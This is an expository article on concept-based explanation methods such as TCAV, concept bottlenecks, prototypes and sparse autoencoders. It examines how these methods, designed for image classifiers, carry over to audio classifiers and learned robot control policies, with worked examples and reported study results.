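# Concept-based explanation for audio classifiers and learned motor control policies

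## What concept-based explanation is, and what changes for sound and movement

Concept-based explanation is a group of methods that explain a neural network's output in terms of concepts, which are properties a person can name or recognise. Examples are "striped" in a photograph, "laughter" in a recording, and "gripper closing" in a robot's movement. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2020, and most were designed for image classifiers. Researchers have since tried to adapt them to networks that classify sound and networks that control robots or simulated bodies.

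A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activation for that input. In a classifier, the last layer gives a score for each class, such as "zebra" or "horse". Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but they are numerous and unlabeled. In ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the activation after the last convolutional layer holds 100,352 numbers per picture (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025, *FastCAV*). An explanation has to summarize these numbers, and it is faithful only if it reports what the network actually relied on.

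### What a heat map leaves out

An older form of explanation, the saliency map or heat map, colours each pixel of a picture by how much it mattered to the score. On a photograph of a zebra, the map might highlight the animal's flank. But the flank has stripes, a colour, an outline and short hair, and the map doesn't show which of these raised the zebra score.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a network that estimates people's ages from portraits. For three sitters, the heat map marked the eye region. The researchers then traced which internal channels had contributed to each answer and found other pictures for which those channels mattered most. Large irises and round eyes had led to the answer "3–7", more visible white of the eye to "25–32", and heavy wrinkles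 and pronounced tear sacs to "60+". These descriptions, which no heat map could have provided, are the researchers' interpretation of the example pictures.

People do badly with heat maps even on simple questions. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written across the bottom. The caption was a possible shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to learn whether each had relied more on the picture or on the words. Fifty online workers who saw only heat maps answered this question correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

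Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test with two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image. Participants who saw maps from Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, spotted the reliance in 74.9% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 52.6%. With Integrated Gradients, another heat-map method, the figures were 53.7% and 49.7%, although this group reported the highest confidence. With concept explanations, they were 89.1% and 72.6%, although participants rated these explanations the least clear. Both experiments were run by inventors of concept methods, and participants in the second knew which flaw to look for. For both reasons, the size of the advantage may not carry over to flaws nobody suspects.

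The benefit of the extra information is easiest to see when a classifier makes a mistake. In *Visual-TCAV*, a 2024 extension of Kim and colleagues' method, the classifier labels an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounts for more than half of the dalmatian score.

### Concept activation vectors

The method of Kim and colleagues lets an analyst test whether a concept matters to a network, for example whether "striped" matters when the network classifies something as a zebra. The analyst collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In one test by Kim and colleagues, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the trained network, records the activations at one chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's boundary is flat in the space of activations.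 The concept activation vector, or CAV, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. The method doesn't change the network, and "striped" need not be among the labels the network learned.

That the boundary exists shows only that the activations carry information about stripes. Whether the zebra score depends on that information is a separate matter, and for this the analyst takes each zebra photograph, nudges its activation a tiny distance along the CAV, and checks whether the score goes up. The rate of change is a directional derivative:

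S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation for photograph x, h is the function by which the remaining layers turn an activation into a zebra score, ∇h is its gradient (how fast the score changes with each number in the activation), and v is the CAV, scaled to length one. The TCAV score, for "testing with CAVs", is the share of the class for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of zebra photographs)

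Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁, which tends to be high for stripes, and a₂, which tends to be high for the outline of an animal. Two pictures of striped cloth give (4, 1) and (6, 1). Two random photographs, which happen to show animals, give (1, 3) and (1, 5). Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a quick way to get the CAV, which is to subtract the average of all the examples, here (3, 2.5), from the average of the concept examples, here (5, 1). The result is (2, −1.5), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length one. A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups would give nearly the same direction, about (0.83, −0.55).

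Now let the zebra score be a₁ × a₂, so that it takes both stripes and an animal to make a zebra. The gradient is then (a₂, a₁), and S works out as 0.8a₂ − 0.6a₁. For ten zebra photographs:

| Zebra photograph | a₁ (stripes) | a₂ (outline) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1.2 |
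| 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 | −1.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | −1.2 |

Eight of the ten values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score uses only the sign of each value, so photograph 8 counts as much as photograph 1.

The derivative is negative for photographs 9 and 10, even though more stripes can never lower the score of a picture with an animal in it in this toy network. This happens because the random photographs contained animals and the cloth did not, so the arrow labelled "striped" also points away from animal outlines. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls this entanglement and reports it in real networks, including a skin lesion classifier where the choice of negative examples changed what a CAV meant. The paper also reports that CAVs for the same concept at different layers affect the network differently, and that a CAV can come to mean "stripes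 on the right of the picture" if the examples mostly have stripes there. It recommends computing CAVs at several layers and checking how related concepts overlap before trusting a score.

Any set of pictures, even an arbitrary one, yields a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. For zebras, this test removed a high but spurious score for "dotted". In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely followed an approximate ground truth.

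CAVs remain in use. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) finds the concepts automatically instead of asking an analyst for them, and draws a heat map for each one.

### Bottlenecks, prototypes, counterfactuals and sparse autoencoders

A concept bottleneck is a layer trained to predict named concepts, and the network computes its answer from those predictions alone. For the zebra photograph, the first part of the network would output values for, say, "striped", "hoofed" and "maned", and the second part would compute the class from those values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g goes from picture to concepts and f from concepts to answer. In the joint version of their training, the network minimises its error on the answer plus λ times its error on the concepts. They cite face and animal recognisers from 2009 that used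 the same idea, but ordinary networks had since become more accurate. On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint bottleneck misclassified 19.9% of birds, against 17.5% for a standard network. The bottleneck does let a person edit a concept and watch the answer change, for example by setting "striped" to zero to see whether the zebra becomes a horse. However, the training examples need concept labels, and labelling a neuron does not prove that it responds to that concept. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

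A prototype is a stored example, or part of one, to which the network compares a new input. To explain the zebra, the network would show a patch of its flank beside a similar patch from a training photograph. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the method into a network called ProtoPNet; earlier work had used whole images as prototypes. ProtoPNet measures the distance d between the activation of each patch of the new picture and that of each prototype, then converts it into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. It keeps the best match for each prototype and adds up the matches with learned weights to get the class scores. A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the stored head of that species and 1.447 against that of a Brewer's sparrow. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest real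 patch of its class, so there is always a picture to show. The method needs no concept labels, but the viewer has to work out what the two patches have in common.

A counterfactual is a minimally changed input, action or course of events that would have led to a different decision or outcome. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) brought the idea into the debate over automated decisions. In their example, a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They drew on the philosophical idea of the "closest possible world" but left open how to measure closeness, since that depends on the case. For images, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, paste in a region from a picture of another class until the classifier changes its answer. If pasting a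 brown horse's flank over a zebra's changes the answer to "horse", the flank mattered to the classification. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw such swaps alongside the training examples.

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the analyst does not choose any concepts beforehand. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, each entry of which is a feature. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list z that is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

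z = σ(E(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b

E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the gap between x and x̂, plus λ times a penalty on how many or how large the active entries are. The zebra's activation might be split into one feature each for stripes, dry grass and legs, which a person would name afterwards by looking at which pictures activate each feature. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, versions from 2011 and 2014 worked directly on images and found features such as edges. The current wave began with language models and then moved to vision. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, stress that features are not guaranteed to match human concepts. For example, "striped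 belly" may split into one feature for the stripes and another for the belly. Larger dictionaries matched the concept labels better, but the matched features tended to respond less reliably when the researchers changed a single attribute in the picture.

### Sound

A recording is a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, usually between 16,000 and 48,000 for each second. Few classifiers of sound start from the raw list. Most receive a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy as brightness. To make one, as McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, describe, software cuts the waveform into overlapping slices of 10 to 30 milliseconds, fades each slice out at its edges, and computes how strong each frequency is within it:

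X(k) = |Σₙ w(n) x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)|

In this formula, x(n) is the slice, N is its length in readings, w(n) is the fade and k is the frequency. The resulting columns, placed side by side, form the spectrogram. Taking the magnitude, shown by the vertical bars, discards the phase (where each wave is in its cycle), so turning a spectrogram back into sound requires estimating the phase.

A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, so engineers can feed it to a network designed for photographs and apply any heat-map method to it. But its likeness to a photograph is superficial. A zebra remains a zebra wherever it appears in a photograph, while a sound pattern that moves up the frequency axis can become a different sound. Enlarging the pattern changes its duration and pitch range. When two sounds occur together, their waveforms add, and both leave energy at the same points of the spectrogram. Wyse (2017),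 in *Audio Spectrogram Representations for Processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls sound objects "transparent" for this reason, whereas a pixel in a photograph almost always belongs to one object. A single sound also spreads over separate frequency bands instead of filling one connected region. Wyse used an image network on spectrograms to give one sound the style of another, and the results were less convincing than those the technique produces with pictures.

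Sounds can overlap in a recording, so a bright spot on a heat map may cover a dog, the traffic behind it, or both. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) observes that most work on audio stops at such maps or at lists of important input measurements, and does not show what the hidden units encode.

### Movement

A policy is a function, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. The observation may be a camera image or a list of joint angles and speeds. The action is often a few continuous values that set the force at each joint or the displacement of a gripper. A rollout is one complete run of a policy in its environment. During a rollout the policy operates in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes what it observes next. While a classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph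 it receives, a robot arm that reaches two centimetres too far to the left may knock over a cup, and will see a different scene from then on.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. For example, *CogACT2* (2026) takes three current camera views, one view from one second earlier and the instruction, and outputs a short sequence of actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) trace VLAs from the first, RT-2, to recent models, which mostly have 3 to 7 billion parameters. They also review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

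### What photographs made easy

Several of the image methods depend on dividing images into pieces. Goyal and colleagues swap regions, ProtoPNet compares patches, and Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe a way to find candidate concepts by cutting photographs into segments and clustering them. An analyst can cut a recording by time or by frequency, but a piece taken where sounds overlap contains all of them. Software that separates the sources solves this problem only if there are several sources. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (2025) notes that one such method does not carry over to emotional speech from a single speaker. A rollout divides into time steps, but a single step is too short to count as "reaching", and no step marks where reaching turns into grasping.

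Image researchers can also often use existing labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues took 60 pictures per concept from Broden, an existing collection that covers colours, textures and objects, and Koh and colleagues used 112 bird attributes that were already labelled. Lee and colleagues warn that a comprehensive labelled set is hard to obtain even for images. Researchers who need recordings of hoarse voices made with different microphones, or examples of a robot "hesitating", may have to collect and label them first.

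Checking the result is also slower for audio. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came out on top, and a reader can see that in a second. Sixty ten-second recordings take ten minutes to hear. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) reports that audio studies mostly look at the spectrogram instead of listening, even though different heat-map methods often highlight different regions for the same model.

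Finally, an image classifier gives one answer per photograph, while a policy's behaviour is a sequence of actions. Explanations of sequences are rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers policies that learn from reward, counted 176 works that explain a policy as a whole, 90 that explain single actions and 13 that explain sequences. Existing explanation methods have to be redefined for sequences. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) proposes that a counterfactual be an alternative series of actions that stays close to the original and leads to a better outcome. TCAV's formula uses the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "zebra", and a policy has no such score. A policy that acts ten times a second for a minute produces 600 actions of several numbers each, so before computing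 any derivative the analyst has to decide which of those numbers to explain, and at which moments.

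## Testing sound classifiers for concepts chosen in advance

A sound classifier gives every class a score, so an analyst can apply the TCAV formula to it unchanged. Finding examples of a concept is harder, because no search engine can find piano pieces by a pattern in the left hand.

### Musical concepts in a composer classifier

Foscarin, Hoedt and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-Based Techniques for "Musicologist-friendly" Explanations in a Deep Music Classifier*, tested a network that identifies which of 13 composers, from Bach to Rachmaninoff, wrote a piano excerpt. Its input is a piano roll, a grid with one row for each of the 88 keys and one column for every 50 milliseconds. The researchers made the rolls from digital records of the keys pianists pressed, not from recorded sound. After training on 20-second excerpts from 462 pieces, the network reached 93% accuracy.

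The researchers built three concept sets of 30 excerpts each. The first was Alberti bass, a classical-period accompaniment in which the left hand plays the notes of a chord one after another. A semi-professional pianist composed all 30 excerpts, varying the key, tempo and right hand as much as possible so that the excerpts had little else in common. For "difficult-to-play music", the researchers sampled pieces by several composers that the score publisher G. Henle grades as difficult. For "contrapuntal texture", in which several independent melodies run at once, they used Bach fugues that the classifier had not seen in training. Ten sets of random excerpts served as negative examples.

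At the network's second-to-last layer, a linear classifier could tell each concept set from random music with more than 90% accuracy, and usually with 100%. The researchers then computed TCAV scores for every composer and kept those that differed reliably from 0.5 over the ten random sets:

| Concept | Raises the score of | Lowers the score of | No consistent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberti bass | Bach, Haydn, Mozart, Beethoven, Brahms | Chopin, Liszt, Debussy, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Scarlatti, Schubert, Schumann |
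| Difficult to play | Schumann, Liszt, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff | Bach, Haydn, Mozart | Scarlatti, Beethoven, Schubert, Chopin, Brahms, Debussy |
| Contrapuntal texture | Bach, Mozart | Schubert, Chopin, Liszt, Debussy | Scarlatti, Haydn, Beethoven, Schumann, Brahms, Scriabin, Rachmaninoff |

Much of this is what a music historian would expect. Haydn and Mozart often used Alberti bass, and Liszt and Rachmaninoff are notoriously hard to play. The link between Alberti bass and Bach or Brahms is odd, and Foscarin and colleagues suspect that the concept was confused with something else, since all their Alberti excerpts also have simple harmony. The result for Bach's counterpoint is weaker than it looks because every example of the concept was by Bach, so the CAV may point towards anything that sets his music apart from that of the other composers.

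Musicologists can test a network for concepts from their own vocabulary instead of interpreting coloured patches on piano rolls. But each concept requires a new set of excerpts, which takes time and expertise to make, and a musicologist may try many concepts before finding one that affects the network's output. The researchers expect concept sets for recorded sound to be even harder to build. Ready-made collections such as *ConceptCaps* (2026), a concept dataset for music models, could save analysts some of this work.

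### How much a CAV depends on its examples

The simple harmony in the Alberti excerpts is an example of entanglement, in which a CAV picks up more than the concept it is named after. Changing the negatives doesn't always help. Nicolson and colleagues used random photographs as negatives for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" in their skin lesion classifier, and the resulting CAVs sorted test pictures correctly only 50 to 65% of the time. When they instead used pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for regular blood vessels resembled only the CAV for irregular blood vessels, probably because both had the same negatives. The researchers concluded that neither version could support a meaningful TCAV score.

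The same doubt applies to the composer study. One pianist wrote all the Alberti excerpts, while the random excerpts came from performances of the concert repertoire, so any habit of that pianist could be part of the CAV.

TCAV's usual significance test, a t-test, can also produce false positives. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried it on concepts and classes that should be unrelated, such as colour and "apron", or texture and "great white shark". The concept came out as significant at every layer they tried, a false positive rate of 100%. The t-test assumes that scores from meaningless directions follow a bell curve. In these networks they didn't, so the test underestimated how much such scores vary by chance.

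Their remedy has two parts. They replace the derivative with a step of fixed length along the CAV and measure how much the class probability changes:

s(x) = h(f(x) + αv) − h(f(x))

Here f, h and v have the same meaning as in TCAV, except that h now gives a probability, and α is the length of the step. The researchers also replace the t-test with a permutation test. The analyst shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a CAV on the shuffled data, and repeats this, for example 500 times. The p-value is the share of these CAVs whose score is at least as extreme as the real CAV's. With both changes, and after correction for the number of tests, the false alarm rate in the two control cases fell to 0%. The new test accounts for part of this drop. When the researchers gave TCAV a permutation test and changed nothing else, its uncorrected false alarm rate on the shark fell only from 100%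 to 60%.

Foscarin and colleagues used a t-test and left the stricter permutation test for future work. Their t-test rejected 16 of the 39 combinations of concept and composer, but the published results don't show how many of the other 23 would pass a permutation test.

The published composer results also cover only one layer, and results can differ between layers. In an image network, Nicolson and colleagues found that for 14% of the concept-class pairs they tried, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result from the rest on whether the concept raised or lowered the score.

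### Concepts from playlists

Music playlists often group tracks by concept. In *Learning Unsupervised Hierarchies of Audio Concepts*, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2022) collected 3,635 playlists from the streaming service Deezer, averaging 75 tracks each, and used each playlist as the example set for one concept, which might be a genre, an instrument, a mood or an activity such as running. They fed spectrograms of 30-second previews to MusiCNN, a network trained to tag music, and used its activations to train one CAV per playlist. The CAVs had an average accuracy of 83.8% on held-out tracks. The researchers dropped the 192 playlists that stayed below 70%, many of which had themes that can't be identified by listening, such as new releases or film soundtracks.

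With 3,443 concepts left, a single song would set off hundreds of overlapping labels, so the researchers arranged them in a tree. They first measured how strongly the tracks of playlist i activate the concept of playlist j:

S(i, j) = average of σ(vⱼ · f(x)) over excerpts x from playlist i

The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1, and two playlists count as connected if the average is at least one half. This gave 1.3 million connections, too many to read. The procedure then ranks the playlists by how often they lie on the shortest path between two others. It adds them to the tree in that order, placing each below the most similar playlist already there. Broad concepts such as rock tend to be near the top, with niche ones further down.

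To check the result, the researchers applied the same procedure to a smaller music collection in which experts had grouped 219 genres and 165 moods. Only 49.1% of the links between genres and 45.1% of the links between moods joined members of the same expert group. Some of the mismatches point to problems with the experts' groups rather than the tree. For example, "Latin" and "Calypso" sound alike, but the experts had put them in separate groups. Other links are harder to defend. In the Deezer tree, "LSD Trip" is the parent of "Stoner Rock", which makes sense, but also of "Rock Christmas".

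The tree also shows that MusiCNN's activations do not separate Japanese from British jazz, which differ mainly in the language of the singing. "Queer Pop" sits next to current pop because only the lyrics differ.

Afchar and colleagues say they want to use the network as a tool to explain music, not to explain the network itself. They compute no derivatives of class scores, so their CAVs don't show which concepts affect MusiCNN's tags.

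### Rewriting an audio embedding as words

Another way to avoid collecting recordings of a concept is to use a word instead. CLAP is a pair of networks, one for sound and one for text, trained on captioned recordings to give each recording and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers). The text network can then turn the word "siren" into a direction in the same space as the recordings' embeddings.

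Zhang, Thomaz and Lu (2025), in *Transformation of audio embeddings into interpretable, concept-based representations*, use this to rewrite the embedding of a recording as a weighted sum of words. Their vocabulary consists of the 2,000 most frequent English tags that people had given to clips in a public sound collection. If z is the embedding of the recording and the columns of C are the embeddings of the words, the method looks for weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

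‖Cw − z‖² + λ‖w‖₁

As with a sparse autoencoder, the first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the weights, a penalty that keeps the list of words short. Suppose there are only three words, "train", "crowd" and "rain", with embeddings at right angles to each other, and that z is 0.80 times "train" plus 0.60 times "crowd" plus 0.05 times "rain". With λ = 0.2, the best solution lowers each weight by 0.1 and sets negative results to zero. This gives 0.70, 0.50 and 0, so "rain" drops out of the explanation. Real word embeddings are not at right angles, so words with related meanings can account for the same part of the sound, and giving more weight to one leaves less for the others.

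To measure how rebuilding the embedding from words affects accuracy, the researchers classified recordings without further training. They compared the rebuilt embedding Cw with the embedding of the sentence "This is a sound of [class label]" for each class and chose the class whose sentence was closest. With 90 to 100 words per recording, accuracy on UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises, was 82.8%, compared with 82.3% for the original embedding. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.7% on ESC-50, which has 50 kinds of sound, and rose from 53.8% to 55.6% on recordings of places such as beaches. About 40 words were enough to match the original embedding's accuracy on most of the datasets, though not on ESC-50 or on AudioSet, which has 527 labels.

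Rewriting the embedding as a weighted sum of words therefore loses almost nothing, but the classification uses the sum, which can be accurate even when the individual words are strange. For a recording with the caption "A person is pouring something metal into a dish", the three words with the largest weights were "rainstick", "gold" and "rattling". When the researchers removed misspellings and synonyms from the vocabulary, the top three became "coffee", "bongo" and "rattle". A third vocabulary, built by grouping similar tags, gave "coin-spinning", "rattling" and "corn". All three sums resembled the original embedding about equally well, with cosine similarities between 0.856 and 0.871 (1 would be a perfect match in direction). A listener would accept "rattling" and probably "coin-spinning", but the weights alone don't show which words to trust.

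The concept vocabulary can also include the name of the class being explained. For the class "beach", the top concept was "beach", which explains nothing. The next concepts, "splashing" and "children", suggest that the recordings came from busy bathing beaches.

No concept vocabulary can recover information that is missing from the embedding. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel et al., 2026) reports that earlier studies disagree on how well CLAP captures qualities such as noise and reverberation.

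### Tags for single neurons

CAVs and word sums describe directions that involve many neurons. Das and Hitzler, in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, tried to name individual neurons. They cut music into three-second pieces and computed 57 acoustic measurements for each, including tempo, loudness and the average frequency of the sound's energy. They then turned measurements into words. A piece is tagged "bright" if its average frequency is in the top quarter of the training data, "dark" if it is in the bottom quarter, and neither if it is in between. Similarly, a waveform that crosses zero unusually often is "noisy" and one that rarely does is "smooth".

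The researchers trained one classifier for five music genres, which reached 94% accuracy, and another for five instruments, which reached 81%. Each had 32 neurons in its last hidden layer. For every neuron, they collected the pieces that drove it to at least 60% of its highest activation and those that left it below 20%. A logic program then searched for a combination of tags that fit the first group and excluded the second, such as "bright and not rich", where "rich" means that the energy is spread over a wide range of frequencies.

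The researchers tested these labels on music they had not used to find them, which for genres came from a different collection. For each neuron, they took ten pieces that matched the tags and counted the label as confirmed if at least five activated the neuron above 60% of its maximum. In the genre classifier, 9 of the 32 neurons passed. In the instrument classifier, four neurons never became active, and 10 of the remaining 28 passed. After a significance test on further pieces, 7 neurons remained in the genre classifier and 9 in the instrument classifier, or 21.9% and 28.1% of all 32 neurons. Related studies of image and text networks had confirmed between 29.7% and 45.3%.

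Ten pieces is a small sample, and a neuron that responds to only 40% of matching music would still respond to at least five out of ten pieces more than a third of the time. The later significance test helps, but it only checks whether matching pieces activate the neuron more strongly than others, which can be true even when the label fits loosely. Two genre neurons received the same label, "noisy and soft", but one responded to 80% of the matching pieces and the other to 10%.

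The choice of input also made a match easier. The classifiers received the same 57 measurements from which the researchers had made the tags, rather than the music itself, so "bright" was a coarse version of a number that each network had been given directly. A network that takes raw sound as input would have to compute something like brightness before any neuron could match the tag. Even with this easier input, more than two thirds of the neurons had no confirmed label.

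### Whether the network uses what it encodes

Neither a neuron's label nor a CAV that sorts examples well shows whether the concept affects the decision. TCAV's derivative is meant to test this, but it can mislead when two concepts occur together in the training data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures in which only triangles could be red. "Red" then had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test data, whatever their colour, so it probably didn't rely on red. The score was high because the CAV for "red" resembled the one for "triangle".

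In such a test, the researchers know the right answer because they planted it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a similar control for sound with concepts that were not chosen in advance. "Laughter" appeared as a concept for the class "applause" only in classifiers whose training data had falsely linked the two.

A concept bottleneck deals with the problem by design, because its answer can depend only on the concepts. Ghia, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept-based approach to Voice Disorder Detection*, built one to tell disordered voices from healthy ones, using recordings and doctors' notes for 385 patients. A language model extracted the concepts from the notes, and the researchers found 20 errors in the 69 files they checked by hand. The network learned to predict nine concepts from the recording, including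 roughness, breathiness, strain and four degrees of hoarseness. Five more, such as smoking and gender, came from the patient.

| Model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Standard network, recording only | 91.3% |
| Bottleneck with predicted concepts | 87.8% |
| Bottleneck with the true concepts | 90.5% |

The last row shows roughly where the loss in accuracy comes from. Restricting the decision to 14 concepts lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the rest comes from errors in predicting the concepts, which the network got right only 84.4% of the time. These gaps are uncertain because there were so few patients, and the standard network's accuracy varied by about four points between the ten splits of the data.

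The comparison also favours the bottleneck in two ways. The bottleneck receives facts about the patient that the standard network does not, and the dataset divides voices into healthy and hoarse, so the concept "hoarseness: absent" is close to the diagnosis itself. A doctor who reads that a voice is disordered because it is moderately hoarse learns how hoarse it is but little about why it is disordered.

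A score called "breathiness" does not necessarily measure breathiness. One cause is that a network trained on concepts and diagnosis together can encode information about the diagnosis in its concept scores. Chen and Hirschberg (2026), in *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment*, address this by separating the two tasks. An audio language model, which takes sound and text and answers in text, learns from clinicians' ratings to score voices from 1 to 5, and a small separate classifier makes the diagnosis. With 14 numbers per speaker, this method detected depression with 86.2% accuracy among 116 people, against 83.9% for the best earlier system in their comparison. But the model's clinical scores had an average correlation of only 0.52 with human ratings (1 would be perfect). The depression result used another list of concepts, including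 slow tempo and reduced pitch variability, which the researchers did not compare with human ratings.

The clearest test of whether a classifier uses a concept is to remove that concept. Zhang and Hain (2026), in *From Speech to Editable Concepts*, reduced each spoken sentence to a few lines of text: the transcript, the speaker's estimated age and sex, and the pitch, loudness and speaking rate on five-step scales. A language model named the emotion from these lines alone. The researchers then deleted one line and recorded which answers changed.

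The first test used CREMA-D, in which actors speak twelve neutral sentences in six emotions. Removing the speaking rate from the descriptions changed 48% of the "neutral" answers to "disgust", all of them for fast speech. This fits the data, where sentences spoken neutrally tend to be fast and those spoken with disgust tend to be slow. The language model had learned from complete descriptions, so part of the effect may come from its unfamiliarity with incomplete ones, but that alone would not explain why only the answers for fast speech changed.

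This transparency greatly reduced performance on CREMA-D. Predictions from the concepts scored 45.6 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance over the emotions, while a model given the audio scored 78.7. Five-step scales for pitch, loudness and rate evidently miss much of what an actor's voice conveys. The scores were much closer on MELD, a set of television dialogues in which the words carry emotion too, with 38.5 for the concepts and 41.1 for the audio model.

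The MELD results also show that a concept can change a model's answers while barely affecting its accuracy. Deleting any one acoustic line changed the overall score by at most 0.3 points. But deleting the loudness level changed 7% of the "happy" answers to "neutral", mostly for loud speech, and changed other answers from "neutral" to "happy".

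## Explanations that can be listened to

A listenable explanation plays back the part of the recording that led to the classifier's decision, and the listener works out what the sound is. Unlike CAVs and concept bottlenecks, this approach doesn't require a list of named concepts before the analysis starts.

### Why a highlighted spectrogram is hard to read

People can learn to read spectrograms, but it takes a lot of practice. *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* (Gabrys, 1990) reviews attempts to teach the skill. The best-known reader, Victor Zue, taught himself with more than 2,000 hours of practice and could then identify about 85% of the speech sounds in a spectrogram. Others needed about 40 hours once he had worked out rules for them to follow.

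Heat maps of speech are hard to interpret partly because the boundaries people see between sounds differ from the ones they hear. On a spectrogram, a vowel followed by a consonant such as "d" looks like two separate shapes, but listeners recognise the consonant partly from the end of the vowel. A heat map that marks the vowel may therefore be showing evidence for the consonant.

Untrained people struggle even to tell spectrograms apart. In a user study for *AudioViewer* (2020), a system that turns sounds into pictures, participants comparing spectrograms answered 76.5% of questions correctly for pairs of speech sounds and 60.0% for words. With generated pictures of faces instead, the figures were 87.0% and 86.0%.

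Experts have trouble with heat maps too. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) drew heat maps for a network that recognises spoken digits. The marked areas differed between "zero" and "one", but the researchers found it hard to link them to speech sounds. According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, Becker and colleagues also proposed making heat maps audible, arguing that this might make them easier to interpret.

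### Switching separated sources on and off

Software has to divide a recording into pieces before it can play back the evidence for a classifier's decision. SLIME, an early method, used rectangles of the spectrogram, which can cut through one sound and include parts of another. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) divides the recording into voices and instruments instead.

Source separation software splits a song into estimated sources, such as vocals, drums and bass, and audioLIME cuts each source into stretches of time. It then makes thousands of remixes (16,384 in the experiments), each with some pieces switched on and the rest off, and the classifier scores every remix. Finally, the method fits a simple formula to the scores:

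g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if piece i is in the remix and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that piece adds to the score. Suppose the score for "rock" is 0.8 for the whole song, 0.3 without the guitar, 0.7 without the drums and 0.2 without either. The guitar gets a weight of 0.5 and the drums 0.1, so the listener hears the guitar first.

The researchers tested this on 100 songs and two music-tagging networks. They gave each network only the highest-weighted pieces and checked whether it still produced the same tag. The networks did so more often with these pieces than with SLIME's rectangles or with pieces picked at random from those with positive weights. For one song tagged "female vocalist", the top three pieces were all stretches of a woman singing.

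*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out that an analyst can also count how often a source such as the vocals matters for a tag across a whole collection, because every song is split into the same types of source. The main weakness is the separation software, which can separate only a few types of source and can add sounds that were not in the recording.

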